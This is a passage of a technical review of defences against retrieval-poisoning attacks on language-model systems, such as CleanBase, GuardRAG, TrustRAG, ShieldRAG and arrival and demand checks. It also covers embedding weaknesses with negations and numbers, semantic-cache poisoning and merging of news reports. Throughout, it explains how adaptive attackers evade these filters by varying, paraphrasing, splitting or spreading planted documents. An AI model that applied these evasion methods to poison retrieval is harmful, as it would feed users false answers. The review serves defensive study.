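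The bound is useful only when *p* is extremely small. For the 2.7 million documents of Natural Questions and 500 planted texts, the bound is about 1% when *p* is one in a million, ignoring the bound's last terms. Jin and colleagues suggest that their threshold keeps *p* below 0.01, but at 0.01 the first part of the bound alone is 36% and the total is far above 100%, so the bound guarantees nothing. The real *p* is probably much lower than 0.01, because the threshold comes from pairs of nearest neighbours, which are more alike than random pairs.

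The proof also treats the similarities between documents as random draws, which fits news poorly. If A and B report the same fire, and so do B and C, then A and C probably resemble each other too. Cliques of honest documents are therefore more common than the formula implies.

A second bound limits the share of planted documents that CleanBase misses. It depends mainly on *s*, the probability that two texts planted for the same target pass the threshold and are linked. A clique of three needs three links, so the bound can't be lower than 1 − s³, which is 27% when *s* is 0.9. The actual share missed can be lower. If five texts are planted, for example, each belongs to six possible groups of three, and only one of those groups has to form a clique for the text to be caught.

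On HotpotQA, CleanBase reduced the success rate of the basic PoisonedRAG attack from 97% to 6%. It found 99% of the planted documents but also flagged 4.0% of the honest ones, or about 209,000 of HotpotQA's 5,233,329 documents. If the attacker planted 500 texts, five for each of 100 questions, CleanBase deleted more than 400 honest documents for every planted one.

The stronger version of PoisonedRAG was harder to detect. On Natural Questions, CleanBase missed 72.6% of the planted texts, and attack success fell only from 91% to 73%. Detection also depended on the embedding model. For the basic attack on the same collection, CleanBase missed 9.6% of the planted texts with its usual embedding model and 92.6% with ANCE.

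Jin and colleagues argue that losing honest documents hardly matters because other documents contain the same information. On HotpotQA questions that the attacker had not targeted, the search found at least one document with the relevant knowledge 81.0% of the time before cleaning and 80.2% after. This is good evidence that the loss hardly matters for ordinary questions about an encyclopedia.

Their second test is weaker. They took 500 honest documents that CleanBase or either of two other detectors had flagged, and had a model write a question about each. On HotpotQA, the search found the source document for 96.4% of these questions before cleaning and 90.0% after. But one of the other detectors had flagged 57.5% of the collection, so CleanBase can have deleted at most about 7% of the sampled documents. The 6.4-point drop is close to what we would expect if the search lost nearly all of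 those.

Average answer quality in this test, measured as the cosine similarity between the model's answer and a reference answer, fell only from 83.4% to 82.8%. This similarity can be high even when the answer contains a wrong name or number.

### TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG

TrustRAG, an earlier filter, uses *k*-means, a method that sorts documents around a chosen number of centres. It always divides the retrieved documents into two groups and treats the tighter one as suspicious, but one group will be tighter even if nobody has planted anything. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a check on how many words the documents in a group share, since planted texts tend to repeat each other's phrases. When no documents were planted, the first stage kept 67% to 88% of the documents with this check and only about half without it.

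When only one document is planted, there is no planted cluster to find, so TrustRAG relies on a second stage. The model writes down relevant information from its training, compares this with the remaining documents, and chooses which information to use. With five planted documents per question on Natural Questions, the two stages together reduced attack success on the open model Llama 3.1 8B from 98% to 2%, and 83% of its answers were correct. The same model got 70% right with no documents, so much of that accuracy probably came from its training. Training would not help a forecasting system asking about last night's fire, which happened after the model was trained.

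In Jin and colleagues' tests without an attack, TrustRAG also made the search worse. On HotpotQA, 60.4% of questions had at least one document with the relevant knowledge after TrustRAG's filtering, compared with 81.0% without a filter.

To reduce such losses, *SeCon-RAG* (Si, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) deletes a document only if two separate filters flag it. The text describes the first as looking for tight clusters, but the printed formula flags documents far from a cluster's centre, presumably by mistake. The second has a language model extract the people, places, purpose and relationships in a document and compare them with those in ten documents that the researchers had checked by hand. A later stage looks for contradictions among the remaining documents.

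Removing a document only when both filters flag it keeps more honest documents, but also more planted ones. Suppose each filter flags 20% of honest documents and 90% of planted ones. If their errors are independent, both filters flag 4% of the honest documents and 81% of the planted ones.

The results partly fit this pattern. Si and colleagues compared SeCon-RAG with TrustRAG on five models and three question sets. With no attack, SeCon-RAG gave more correct answers in 14 of the 15 comparisons, and its accuracy averaged 5.6 percentage points higher across all 15. Under the heaviest attack on HotpotQA, more attacks succeeded against SeCon-RAG than against TrustRAG on two of the models (10.9% versus 3.0% on Llama 3.1 8B, and 8.0% versus 2.7% on DeepSeek-R1). The two methods were about equal on the other three models. The methods also differ in their later stages, so the two-filter rule may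 not explain all of these results.

### Honest documents that the filters delete

Jiao and colleagues tested GuardRAG on three kinds of search with no poisoned documents. The first was an ordinary search, the second included extra near-identical copies of correct passages, and the third included paraphrases of correct passages. The table gives the average number of documents that each step removed from the ten retrieved.

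| Search results | Collapsed as near-duplicates | Deleted as a cluster | Honest documents removed | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.34 | 0.80 | 11.4% | 90% |
| With copies | 2.22 | 0.50 | 27.2% | 90% |
| With paraphrases | 0.00 | 3.56 | 35.6% | 72% |

This is the most direct comparison of collapsing and deleting. With copies, GuardRAG removed more than a quarter of the documents without changing accuracy, because most removals left another copy in place. No paraphrase reached the 0.98 threshold, so they all went on to the clustering step, where they looked like a coordinated attack. GuardRAG deleted an average of 3.56 documents per question, and accuracy fell by 18 points. Additional correct passages should have made the questions easier, so the filter probably caused the drop.

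News about a single event often resembles the third search, because eyewitness accounts and rewritten agency stories vary in wording. Lowering GuardRAG's first threshold would collapse more of these reports before the clustering step could delete them, but it would also collapse more of the planted reports, leaving one copy of the false claim.

Removing a planted cluster can also remove honest documents. One question was which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in. Five planted documents placed the town in Montgomery County, four honest ones placed it or the neighbouring township in Lehigh County, and the tenth listed apartments to rent. GuardRAG's threshold came to 0.697, just below the limit of 0.702, and at that distance the first nine documents formed a single cluster. GuardRAG deleted all nine, leaving the model only the rental listing. The model still answered correctly, presumably because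 it had learned the answer in training.

Li and colleagues found a much larger loss with CoordGuard. When it always deleted the most suspicious group, accuracy without an attack fell from 32.8% to 19.2%, and it removed passages from about 90% of honest searches. GuardRAG probably deletes less because its clusters need at least three documents and its distance limit is fixed. CoordGuard accepts a pair and compares it with the other pairs from the same search, so one pair nearly always stands out. It also starts with five passages, so each deletion leaves the model with less to read.

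A minimum score can prevent many of these deletions. Li and colleagues ran CoordGuard on honest searches, recorded the scores, and let it delete a group only if its score was unusually high by comparison. Setting the minimum this way requires no examples of attacks. But the scores of honest and poisoned searches overlap a great deal. A randomly chosen poisoned search scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one in only 66% to 74% of cases, depending on the embedding model, compared with 50% for guessing. With one such minimum, accuracy without an attack was 31.5%, almost as high as with no filter, but the attack still succeeded in 33.1% of the cases in which a planted passage reached the model.

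## How the filters hold when attackers vary their text

In the tests described so far, the attackers did nothing to avoid the filters. An *adaptive attacker* knows about the defence and changes the attack to get around it. The obvious way to avoid a filter that deletes tight clusters is to make the planted texts less alike, but they still have to match the question and make the same false claim.

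How much an attacker can vary planted texts depends on how similar to the question a document must be to appear in the results. In the 100,000-document collection used in *Coverage Is Not Containment* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026), a cosine similarity of about 0.68 to the question was enough to reach the top ten. If planted texts each differ from the question in their own way, their similarity to one another is roughly the square of their similarity to the question. Texts at 0.98 would have a similarity of about 0.96 to each other, and texts at 0.70 only about 0.49. An attacker whose texts start near 0.98 can therefore make them much less similar to the question, and so to each other, and still have them appear in the results.

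This calculation assumes that an attacker can place embeddings anywhere. A real text has to produce the chosen embedding and also influence the model's output, so only experiments can show how much varying the text weakens an attack.

### What variation costs the attacker

Jin and colleagues tested CleanBase, which deletes groups of closely similar documents from a whole collection, against two adaptive versions of the PoisonedRAG attack. One attacker knew how CleanBase works but not its settings, and used a language model to reword the planted texts so that they differed from one another. The other knew everything about CleanBase and the question-answering system, and used the embedding models to make the texts less alike. The table gives averages over six collections.

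| | Rewording | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Planted documents missed, ordinary attack | 5.7% | 34.2% |
| Planted documents missed, adapted attack | 20.3% | 96.1% |
| Attack success without a filter, ordinary attack | 52.7% | 48.8% |
| Attack success without a filter, adapted attack | 46.8% | 38.7% |
| Attack success with CleanBase, adapted attack | 20.0% | 37.3% |

CleanBase still stopped more than half of the reworded attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. It missed nearly every document planted by the attacker with full knowledge, and lowered that attacker's success rate by only 1.4 percentage points.

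Making the texts less alike had already reduced that attacker's success rate by about 10 points before any filter ran, mainly because fewer planted documents reached the model. Jin and colleagues credit CleanBase with the whole fall from 48.8% to 37.3%. This is reasonable if the attacker would otherwise have used the stronger attack, but nearly all of that fall came from the attacker weakening the texts. The effect of varying the texts also differed widely between datasets. Without a filter, success fell from 90% to 60% on Natural Questions but rose from 17% to 20% on FEVER, a fact-checking collection.

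An attacker can also plant just two documents, too few for CleanBase to detect. On a collection of financial texts, planting two documents instead of five lowered the basic attack's success rate from 42% to 29%.

Jiao and colleagues ran two similar tests on GuardRAG, which deletes the most suspicious cluster from a question's search results. In one test, they divided five planted documents into a group of three and a group of two with different meanings. The attack succeeded 76% of the time without GuardRAG and 6% with it. GuardRAG removed 99% of the planted documents even though it deletes only one cluster per question, so the two groups had probably merged. If the groups had stayed separate, deleting the larger one would have removed only 60%. The test therefore provides little evidence about how well GuardRAG works when an attacker keeps the groups separate.

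In the other test, the attacker could check candidate texts against GuardRAG and choose a set that was harder to isolate. GuardRAG removed 72% of the planted documents and still prevented most of the attacks, but 23% succeeded, compared with 6% of ordinary attacks on the same questions. Varying the text seems to have barely weakened the attack itself, since the adapted and ordinary attacks both succeeded 77% of the time with no filter. The only visible drawback for the attacker was that fewer than three planted documents reached the top ten in 7% of searches.

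Two other papers report different drawbacks for the attacker. The attack in *Combating Knowledge Corruption in Agent Systems* (2026) produces varied documents that blend in better with honest ones but match particular questions less precisely. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) found that none of its defence-aware attacks did better than the plain attack, even with the defence switched off. One of them could produce planted text for only 32 of 72 targets. On those 32 it did not differ significantly from the plain attack, so its main drawback was that it could not be used on the other 40.

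### Paraphrase

Changing a text's words is easier than changing its embedding. In *TRIS*, Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) tested a three-layer defence. The first layer groups fifty retrieved documents by their embeddings, using a different embedding model from the one used for the search, and keeps the largest group. The second deletes documents that begin by repeating the question, as many planted documents do. The optional third layer asks a language model whether each document contradicts the model's prior knowledge.

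The researchers then paraphrased the part of each planted document that repeated the question.

| Attack success | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, question repeated | 55% | 70% |
| No defence, question paraphrased | 45% | 77% |
| First two layers, question repeated | 3% | 8% |
| First two layers, question paraphrased | 32% | 44% |

Paraphrasing the planted documents had almost no effect on the search, which still returned an average of 4.97 of the five on Natural Questions and all five on HotpotQA. Without a defence, the attack succeeded less often on one set of questions and more often on the other, so paraphrasing did not consistently weaken it.

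Paraphrasing weakened only the layer that checks wording. Used alone, the clustering layer let 33% of the original attacks and 32% of the paraphrased ones succeed on Natural Questions, and 44% of each on HotpotQA. However, clustering was already much weaker than the wording layer against the original attacks.

Adding the third layer reduced the success rate of the paraphrased attack on Natural Questions from 32% to 15% and raised the share of correct answers from 43% to 61%. It also added 16 to 19 seconds per question. Like TrustRAG's second stage, this layer depends on what the model learned in training. When Munir and colleagues tried ten questions about events that happened after the model's training, the layer made no judgement on any of them. Because it keeps documents it cannot judge, it did no harm but gave no protection. If an attacker paraphrases, the success rate against a system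 reading about last night's fire is therefore likely to be closer to 32% than to 15%.

Another layered defence did worse. In *TriShieldRAG* (2026), all 500 documents from an adapted attacker got past the first of three filters.

### Documents from several attack methods

Planted texts are also less alike when they come from different attack methods. In *ShieldRAG*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) chose one of three methods at random for each planted document and compared their defence, also called ShieldRAG, with the two-stage filter TrustRAG. The table shows attack success on Llama 3.1 8B.

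| Questions and attack | No defence | TrustRAG | ShieldRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, PoisonedRAG only | 97% | 7% | 10% |
| HotpotQA, mixed | 88% | 21% | 14% |
| Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG only | 93% | 2% | 2% |
| Natural Questions, mixed | 64% | 13% | 5% |
| MS MARCO, PoisonedRAG only | 88% | 5% | 3% |
| MS MARCO, mixed | 66% | 14% | 10% |

Mixing the three methods lowered the attack's success by 9 to 29 points against an undefended system but raised it against both defences. The drop was partly due to one weak method, which succeeded in at most 28% of cases by itself. An attacker with three good methods would probably lose less. The increase against TrustRAG can't be attributed to the failure of clustering alone, because TrustRAG's second stage also affects its results.

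ShieldRAG discards documents that share unusually few or many words with the question, rather than looking for clusters. The model then answers from each remaining document separately, and ShieldRAG uses each answer to search for documents it has not already used. The model keeps the claims that the new documents support and combines them with its own knowledge. If one planted report says the Dresden factory will close for good, ShieldRAG would search for other reports of a permanent closure instead of relying on the first one.

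This method takes nine model calls per question and nearly five times as long as a plain system. It also relies on what the model learned in training, though less than TRIS's third layer does. Without that knowledge, the mixed attack's success rate rose from 5% to 14% on Natural Questions and from 14% to 21% on HotpotQA.

Wei and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the limits of ShieldRAG's word filter and could rewrite documents to fit within them. With up to ten rewrites per question, the average number of planted documents that passed the first filter rose from 1.07 to 2.27 out of five, and attack success rose from 20% to 27%. The increase in attack success was small because many questions already had a planted document in the second search, and reading one did not always change the answer. The researchers did not test an attacker who could see the final answers or plant documents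 for the follow-up searches to find. Targeting the follow-up searches would be a natural choice, since ShieldRAG rates a claim as credible when a new search supports it.

### Ten documents that each look harmless

A system can also check documents when they arrive, before anyone searches for them. *When Global Gating Is Enough* (2026) describes an *admission gate* that rejects any document likely to appear in the results for many unrelated questions. The gate counts how many of a stored set of test questions would retrieve the new document. The paper does not cover attacks on a single question, which are the kind Pathak and Sharma used.

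The researchers tested their gate on 5,570 questions, and it rejected 1% of honest documents. Ten planted documents, each relevant to one target question, took an average of 9.96 of the top ten places. The researchers also ran a complete question-answering system with the open model Qwen2.5-7B. It repeated the planted claim for 88% of the target questions and never did so without the attack. When planted documents took all ten places, the model had no honest document to compare the claim with, and a vote among documents, as in RobustRAG, would also have failed.

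The gate was weakest on subjects that few of its test questions covered. A single document aimed directly at the target passed the gate for 61% of questions on these outlying subjects, compared with 38% of questions on central ones. Such subjects resemble data voids on the open web.

Since each document looked harmless alone, Pathak and Sharma added checks on documents that arrive together. One check, which looks for a burst of near-duplicates, caught every naive attack when set to flag 1% of honest bulk uploads on a single topic. But when they varied the planted documents more, the documents passed both the gate and the burst check and took all ten places.

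Another check counts how often documents from one batch match the same test questions. With all three checks running, the adapted attack held an average of 4.5 of the top ten places. Beyond a certain point, more variation weakened the attack because some documents no longer reached the top ten.

Stricter filter settings did not help. The attack kept its 4.5 places at every setting that flagged up to 10% of honest topical uploads, and the only setting that stopped it flagged all of those uploads. Using more test questions weakened the attack, which held 8.8 places with 1,114 questions and 4.5 with 5,570. On a second collection, made up of general web pages, it held 7.8.

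These figures probably overstate what someone writing ordinary articles could do. In the tests of the combined checks, the researchers planted embeddings directly, with no text behind them. When they searched for real strings of words to match, they got gibberish, which a simple fluency filter flagged every time. The fluent documents behind the 88% figure passed the fluency filter and the gate, but the researchers don't report running them through the other two checks. Those documents all repeated one question's wording and made one claim, so the burst check might well have caught them. It is also unknown how often a model would repeat the claim if planted documents held 4.5 places instead of ten.

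### A limit on what any arrival check can do

Pathak and Sharma argue that better checks of this kind would not solve the problem. Their proposition compares batches of planted documents with honest batches on one topic:

share of planted batches flagged − share of honest batches flagged ≤ TV

TV is the *total variation distance* between honest and planted batches. It is 0 if the two kinds have the same distribution and 1 if their distributions don't overlap. If TV is 0.03, a filter that flags 1% of honest batches can catch at most 4% of planted ones.

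A filter divides all possible batches into those it flags and those it passes. TV is defined as the largest difference in probability that any such division can produce, so no filter can produce a larger one. This also holds for a filter that decides partly at random, because it is a mixture of such divisions. The attacker can vary the documents by whatever amount makes TV smallest.

The proposition assumes that the filter uses only the embeddings of documents that arrive together and a fixed set of test questions. It does not cover filters that also use information about who published a document or what users later ask. It also assumes that the planted and honest batches are the same size.

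The inequality follows from these assumptions, but it holds for any two kinds of batch, including ones that are easy to tell apart. It limits a filter only if TV is small, and the evidence that TV is small comes from an experiment. Pathak and Sharma trained a classifier on thousands of planted and honest batches, using every measurement an arrival check could make. The result depended entirely on which honest batches they used.

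The classifier perfectly separated attacks from honest batches taken unaltered from the collection, including tight groups of documents on niche subjects. The researchers argue that this comparison is too easy, because the classifier only has to detect that planted documents lie in a part of the embedding space that the test questions hardly cover. To represent honest uploads on very narrow subjects, they moved the embeddings of real batches to the kind of location an attack would use. The classifier did no better than chance at distinguishing these moved batches from attacks. At a 1% false-alarm rate on a stream of honest uploads that included the moved batches, it caught 4.2% of attacks and flagged 3.8% of the moved batches.

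The impossibility claim therefore depends on the assumption that honest uploads of this kind exist. The researchers created their examples by moving embeddings, and naturally occurring niche topics did not behave the same way. A classifier's failure also doesn't prove that TV is small, since a better classifier might succeed.

News may fit the assumption better than the collections in the experiment do. Before the fire, hardly anyone would have written about that factory in Dresden. The next morning, forty similar reports appear on a subject that no test question covers. It would be hard to tell from their embeddings alone whether they describe a real fire or an invented one.

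The proposition concerns filters that have to tell planted batches from honest ones. Deduplication collapses clusters without making that distinction, so the proposition does not rule it out.

### Detecting attacks from what users ask

Pathak and Sharma work around the limit by waiting until people search. Their detector checks whether recently added documents dominate a question's results, and how many different questions retrieve the same new group. Genuine documents on a new subject should appear for many people's questions, while a group planted to target one question should appear for almost no others.

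The researchers tested this with 300 attacks and 300 honest uploads on new topics. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector caught every attack. It also raised no alarm on 714 ordinary questions for which the system had retrieved new honest documents.

The jump from 4.2% to 100% may exaggerate the value of watching demand. The honest uploads in this test attracted questions of their own, so they may have been closer to the natural topics that the arrival classifier also separated perfectly. The attacks also did not adapt to the new detector. Pathak and Sharma name four situations in which its signal would weaken, none of which they measured: the target question is already popular, the attack covers several questions, the planted documents are no longer new, or someone creates artificial demand for them.

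The method is hard to apply to an aggregating system because such a system may have no users asking questions. The OECD's incident monitor processes every article in its feed, so there is no demand to observe. A trading system that reviews the same hundred companies every week creates the same demand for each company, whatever the news.

Forecasting agents all search to answer the same question. In Zhang and Stadie's version of the AIA Forecaster, ten agents with six searches each could make sixty searches about the Dresden factory. Honest reports of last night's fire would be new, similar to one another and relevant only to that question. The detector would treat this pattern as an attack, so it could discard news the agents need for the forecast.

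The signal could work for a service that answers many unrelated questions from one store, provided enough people ask about each new event. An operator without such users could try to measure demand from other sources, such as the number of people who read a story, but a false rumour can also attract many readers. Pathak and Sharma did not test their detector on a news stream or on any collection that changes over time.

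### Why the studies reach different conclusions

The studies' results differ partly because their attackers had different capabilities. Paraphrasing needs only a language model and defeats checks on wording. It is much less effective against filters based on embeddings, which were defeated only by attackers who could use the embedding model or get feedback from the filter. Pathak and Sharma's attacker was stronger still, since it knew every stored test question and could place embeddings without writing a text. Someone publishing articles to influence a forecasting system would usually know much less, though they might guess that the system uses a popular open embedding model.

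GuardRAG has the question and the competing documents, CleanBase has the whole collection but not the question, and an arrival check has only the current batch. Pathak and Sharma found that if a store is split into parts that each check only their own arrivals, an attacker can spread documents across the parts so that none of them receives a detectable burst. A group of agents that each filter only their own reading would have the same weakness.

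Jin, Jiao and their colleagues also measured success differently from Pathak and Sharma. They counted wrong answers, whereas Pathak and Sharma counted places in the search results. A model given five planted and five honest documents may still answer correctly, so Pathak and Sharma's 4.5 places cannot be compared with GuardRAG's 23%.

The choice of honest documents probably matters most for news. CleanBase flagged about 2% of honest documents on average, but three of its six collections, including the largest, consist of Wikipedia articles, which mostly cover different subjects. A filter can apply a fairly strict similarity test to those articles without deleting many, so an attacker has to vary the texts a lot to escape. When many honest documents are alike, as in coverage of a single event, the operator has to tolerate tighter clusters to keep them. An attacker then needs less variation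 to pass and gives up less relevance to the question.

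## When the filter merges or discards true reports

A filter can hide a true report even when nobody is attacking. GuardRAG deleted correct paraphrases because they lay close together, and ordinary deduplication can drop a report because it closely resembles one about something else.

Suppose Nordhem, an invented maker of kitchen appliances, recalls 12,000 K20 kettles on 2 June because the base can overheat. On 9 June it recalls 12,500 K30 kettles for the same reason and reuses the wording of the first announcement. The news agency stories about the two recalls differ in little more than a model number, a date and a quantity, so a system that merges similar reports may count one recall instead of two. If each recall is three times as likely at a firm that regulators are about to investigate as at other firms, one recall raises the probability of an investigation from 10% to 25%, while two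 independent recalls raise it to 50%.

### Three ways to lose a true report

In the kettle example, the filter merges a new event into an older cluster. The ten-day window that Škvorc and colleagues allow for a story doesn't prevent this, because both recalls fall within it. The method of Kargarzadeh and colleagues could label the second recall a follow-up to the first, and some of the 55% of articles they counted as follow-ups may report new events of this kind.

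A system can also merge a correction or denial with the original claim. Suppose the agency reports that the K20 injured twelve people, then sends out the same story with one sentence changed to say it injured nobody. If the system keeps the first version and drops the second as a duplicate, the model reads only the false claim.

The third failure can happen even when every report in a cluster belongs there. If one newspaper wrongly reports that Nordhem has recalled all its kettles, and the system picks that article to represent the cluster, the model never receives the accurate ones. Repetition can have the same effect. Lyu and colleagues assign each cluster its most frequent date, so thirty reprints with a wrong date would override two corrected versions.

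### Small edits that change the meaning

Filters that compare embeddings are prone to these errors because embedding similarity depends heavily on how much wording two texts share. A denial can repeat a claim with one word added, while an honest retelling may replace nearly every word. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) measured this word overlap in short instructions and found an average Jaccard similarity to the original of about 0.72 for reversed instructions and 0.06 for faithful rewrites.

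*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares a long sentence about research grants with a more emphatic version and a negated one. *Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) tests 8,327 short texts. For each, a language model wrote a near-copy with one altered fact, such as a name, number or direction, and a rewrite that kept all the facts. The table shows the cosine similarity of each changed text to its original.

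| Change to the text | Same meaning? | Similarity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Withhold the study drug" becomes "Administer the study drug" | No | 0.96 | Frias |
| The sentence about grants, negated | No | 0.98 | *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* |
| The sentence about grants, made more emphatic | Yes | 0.96 | *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* |
| One fact altered (average) | No | 0.99 | Adeola |
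| Rewritten with the same facts (average) | Yes | 0.83 | Adeola |

In Adeola's test, the altered copy scored higher than the faithful rewrite for 99.58% of the texts. But Adeola tested only one small embedding model, and the rewrites were about five times as long as the originals. Longer rewrites scored lower, so length probably accounts for part of the gap.

Embedding models also have trouble with numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested 13 of them on numerical details in text and found an average accuracy of 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that in 19 of 24 models, similarity followed how numbers are written more closely than their value. Such a model could rate 2,999 as more similar to 29,999 than to 3,000.

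In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) found that embedding search could not reliably distinguish between similar facts containing names and numbers, such as how strongly a drug inhibits one protein or another. When many stored facts were nearly identical, the search ranked the right one first 20% of the time, no better than picking at random from the similar candidates. Hassani, Romero and colleagues (2026) found in *TEMPS* that embedding search also has trouble with dates, matching topics well but often returning passages about the wrong period.

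Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Under Contradiction*, edited documents to support the opposite of one claim, producing about 63,000 pairs. When the edit changed less than 2% of the characters, two current embedding models scored the original above the edited version in 58% and 56% of pairs. BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, did so in 84%. The search topic was the same for both versions, so equal scores are not necessarily mistakes, but they show how little reversing a claim changes an embedding model's score.

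Embeddings preserve some of the distinction between reversals and paraphrases. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared the same number of words with the original, the best two of nine setups gave the paraphrase the higher score 79% to 90% of the time. But real paraphrases usually share far fewer words with the original than reversals do. The best threshold also shifted by a median of 0.26 between pairs with many shared words and pairs with few, so no single threshold suited both. The exact figures are uncertain because Frias had only ten pairs of each kind per task.

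The same study tested a redundancy filter from LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, at its default threshold of 0.95. The filter dropped the dissenting document between 20% and 90% of the time.

Further training helps only partly. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) trains embedding models on contrasting examples written by a language model. Adeola trained a model in a similar way on examples with altered facts, which raised the share of texts for which the faithful rewrite scored higher from 0.4% to 29%. But the model became worse at finding texts with the same content in a large collection, and it sometimes gave high scores to texts that made false claims about the right people.

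### Wrong answers from semantic caches

The best-studied case of this error is the *semantic cache*, which stores a language model's past answers to save computation. When a new question is similar enough to a stored one, the cache returns the stored answer without running the model. "How do I pause my subscription" and "how do I cancel my subscription" are very similar questions, but a customer who asks how to pause and gets the stored answer about canceling may lose the subscription.

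In *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, Xin and Abouelseoud (2026) measured how often this happens without an attacker by replaying 60,000 chatbot prompts and 150,000 search queries. Percentages in the table are shares of all requests.

| Similarity threshold | Prompts answered from cache | Prompts answered wrongly | Searches answered from cache | Searches answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
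| 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 85.6% | 34.3% |
| 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.2% | 28.1% | 4.7% |
| 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.7% | 10.9% | 1.4% |

Raising the threshold to 0.99 removed most of the errors, mainly because the cache answered far fewer requests. It still gave wrong answers to about one in eight of the searches it answered. A human check found that some answers marked wrong at high similarity were acceptable, so the true error rates are lower.

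The researchers also added a second check for similarities between 0.80 and 0.97, in which a small model read the new question and the stored answer. With an unmodified model, the check worked slightly better than a higher threshold on the chatbot prompts and worse on the searches. Once the model was trained on labelled examples from the same data, the check beat the higher threshold in all 18 comparisons, which included a third dataset. It added an average of 9 to 19 milliseconds per request. But training made results worse when more than about 30% of the labels were wrong, and on customer-support messages whose content changed over several years. A news system that checks doubtful merges this way would probably need fresh labelled examples as the news changes.

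An attacker can cause false matches by getting a cache to store a bad answer that it later gives to other users. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied how to stop this in *Similarity Is Not Validity* and found that honest and poisoned entries overlap in similarity, because similarity compares two questions while a correct match depends on whether the stored answer fits the new question. If both questions ask for the tallest mountain in the Alps and the stored answer is the Matterhorn, the similarity is high but the answer is wrong. An embedding also compresses a text into a fixed number of values and can lose details that matter, which a better comparison of the same two embeddings cannot recover.

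Their defence therefore goes back to the stored text. The first check, *Deletion Gain*, removes parts of the stored question and compares each shortened version with the new question:

Deletion Gain = highest similarity of any shortened version − similarity of the full version

Shortening an honest paraphrase usually makes it less similar to the new question. If the full version scores 0.93 and the best shortened one 0.91, the gain is −0.02 and the entry passes. A positive gain suggests that the stored question contains something the new one doesn't ask for. The extra words can be harmless, as with "please answer briefly", so the second check tests whether they affected the stored answer. The cache rejects the entry only if both checks flag it.

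Zhang and colleagues then tested an attacker who searched for entries that would escape the first check. The attack success rate was 0.262 without the defence and 0.025 with it. The defence rejected only 33% of these entries, but because they had been chosen to evade the check, the ones it accepted rarely contained the attacker's answer.

The researchers set the defence to reject about 5% of honest matches. In a replay of one stream of requests, it blocked every poisoned answer, and the share of requests answered from the cache fell from 100% to 92.6%. The checks don't carry over directly to news, because a news report has no stored answer to test. But the same principle applies when merging reports, where similarity can suggest a match and something in the texts themselves has to confirm it.

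### Comparing facts before merging

A system can get that confirmation by having a language model extract the main facts of each report: who, what, when and how many. The table applies this to the Nordhem recalls, using invented similarity values.

| | First recall, agency story | Second recall, agency story | First recall, local newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | Nordhem | Nordhem | Nordhem |
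| Product | K20 kettle | K30 kettle | K20 kettle |
| Date of recall | 2 June | 9 June | 2 June |
| Units | 12,000 | 12,500 | 12,000 |
| Similarity to the first story | – | 0.96 | 0.84 |

With a similarity threshold of 0.90 and no other check, the system merges the two recalls and treats the local newspaper's story as a separate event. Both decisions are wrong. A better rule uses a lower threshold, say 0.75, to propose pairs, and merges them only if the firm, product and date agree. This rule keeps the recalls apart and groups the local story with the first recall.

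The system should merge two reports of the same recall even if they give different numbers of units, and record the discrepancy. If Nordhem corrects the number from 12,000 to 21,000, a rule that required equal quantities would count the correction as a second recall.

An article from 10 June that mentions a recall "last week" means the first one, but software can only work this out from the publication date. Even with that date, "earlier this month" could mean either recall. Hassani and colleagues turn each time expression into a span of time and add a separate date score to the similarity score. On a benchmark of similar passages about different times, this method ranked the right passage first for 25.4% of questions, compared with 19.9% for the best earlier method.

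*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) grouped 264,776 news reports of AI incidents by comparing facts extracted from them. In an early trial, chains of matching reports merged more than 260,000 of them into a single cluster. A later, stricter method required every report in a cluster to match every other. In a test with 351 real incidents, it produced 476 clusters, so counting clusters would have overstated the number of incidents by 36%.

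RiskNet also drops reports that lack basic facts, such as a named actor and either a date or a place. In a separate test, this screening kept only 76% of the reports that described a concrete incident. The system extracts dates and places, but neither is on the list of features it uses to compare reports, so it might merge two similar incidents that happened a week apart at the same company.

Some systems that manage agents' stored notes have simpler rules. *MemMA* (2026) tells a model never to merge notes about different dates or different occurrences of the same activity. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) tells it to treat a fact as new when it can't decide whether to merge it. Such rules keep real events from being lost in a merge, but they cause more double counting. They also help an attacker who puts a different date in each planted report, since every copy then counts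 as a new event.

### Keeping disagreements visible

When reports of one event contradict each other, the system can pass both versions to the model that makes the judgment. *MELD* (Lovén, Sauvola and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for agents that exchange stored knowledge. An agent can insert an incoming claim as new, merge it with an existing claim, link it to a related one, record a conflict, or reject it as out of date. It decides based on whether the claims have the same content and scope, how similar their embeddings are, and whether a separate model finds a contradiction. If the claims conflict, the agent keeps both. On labelled pairs, the method had a false-merge rate of 1.3%.

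That rate may be higher on other material. Frias tested a similar contradiction model on altered instructions, and it scored 0.83 on the original examples but 0.53 on separately written ones (chance is 0.5).

*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* resolves contradictions by replacing the older fact with the newer one as the current truth. This works when the world has changed, but in a news system it would let one false denial displace a true report.

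A summary of the cluster can also keep both sides. *MEMOIR* (2026) instructs a model to keep conflicting statements with their dates and conditions, without choosing between them. Before the merged text replaces the originals, at least 60% of a panel of model judges must agree that nothing is missing, and at least 45% of the original content words must remain. The word requirement protects denials only weakly, because it ignores very common words, and standard lists of such words often include "not".

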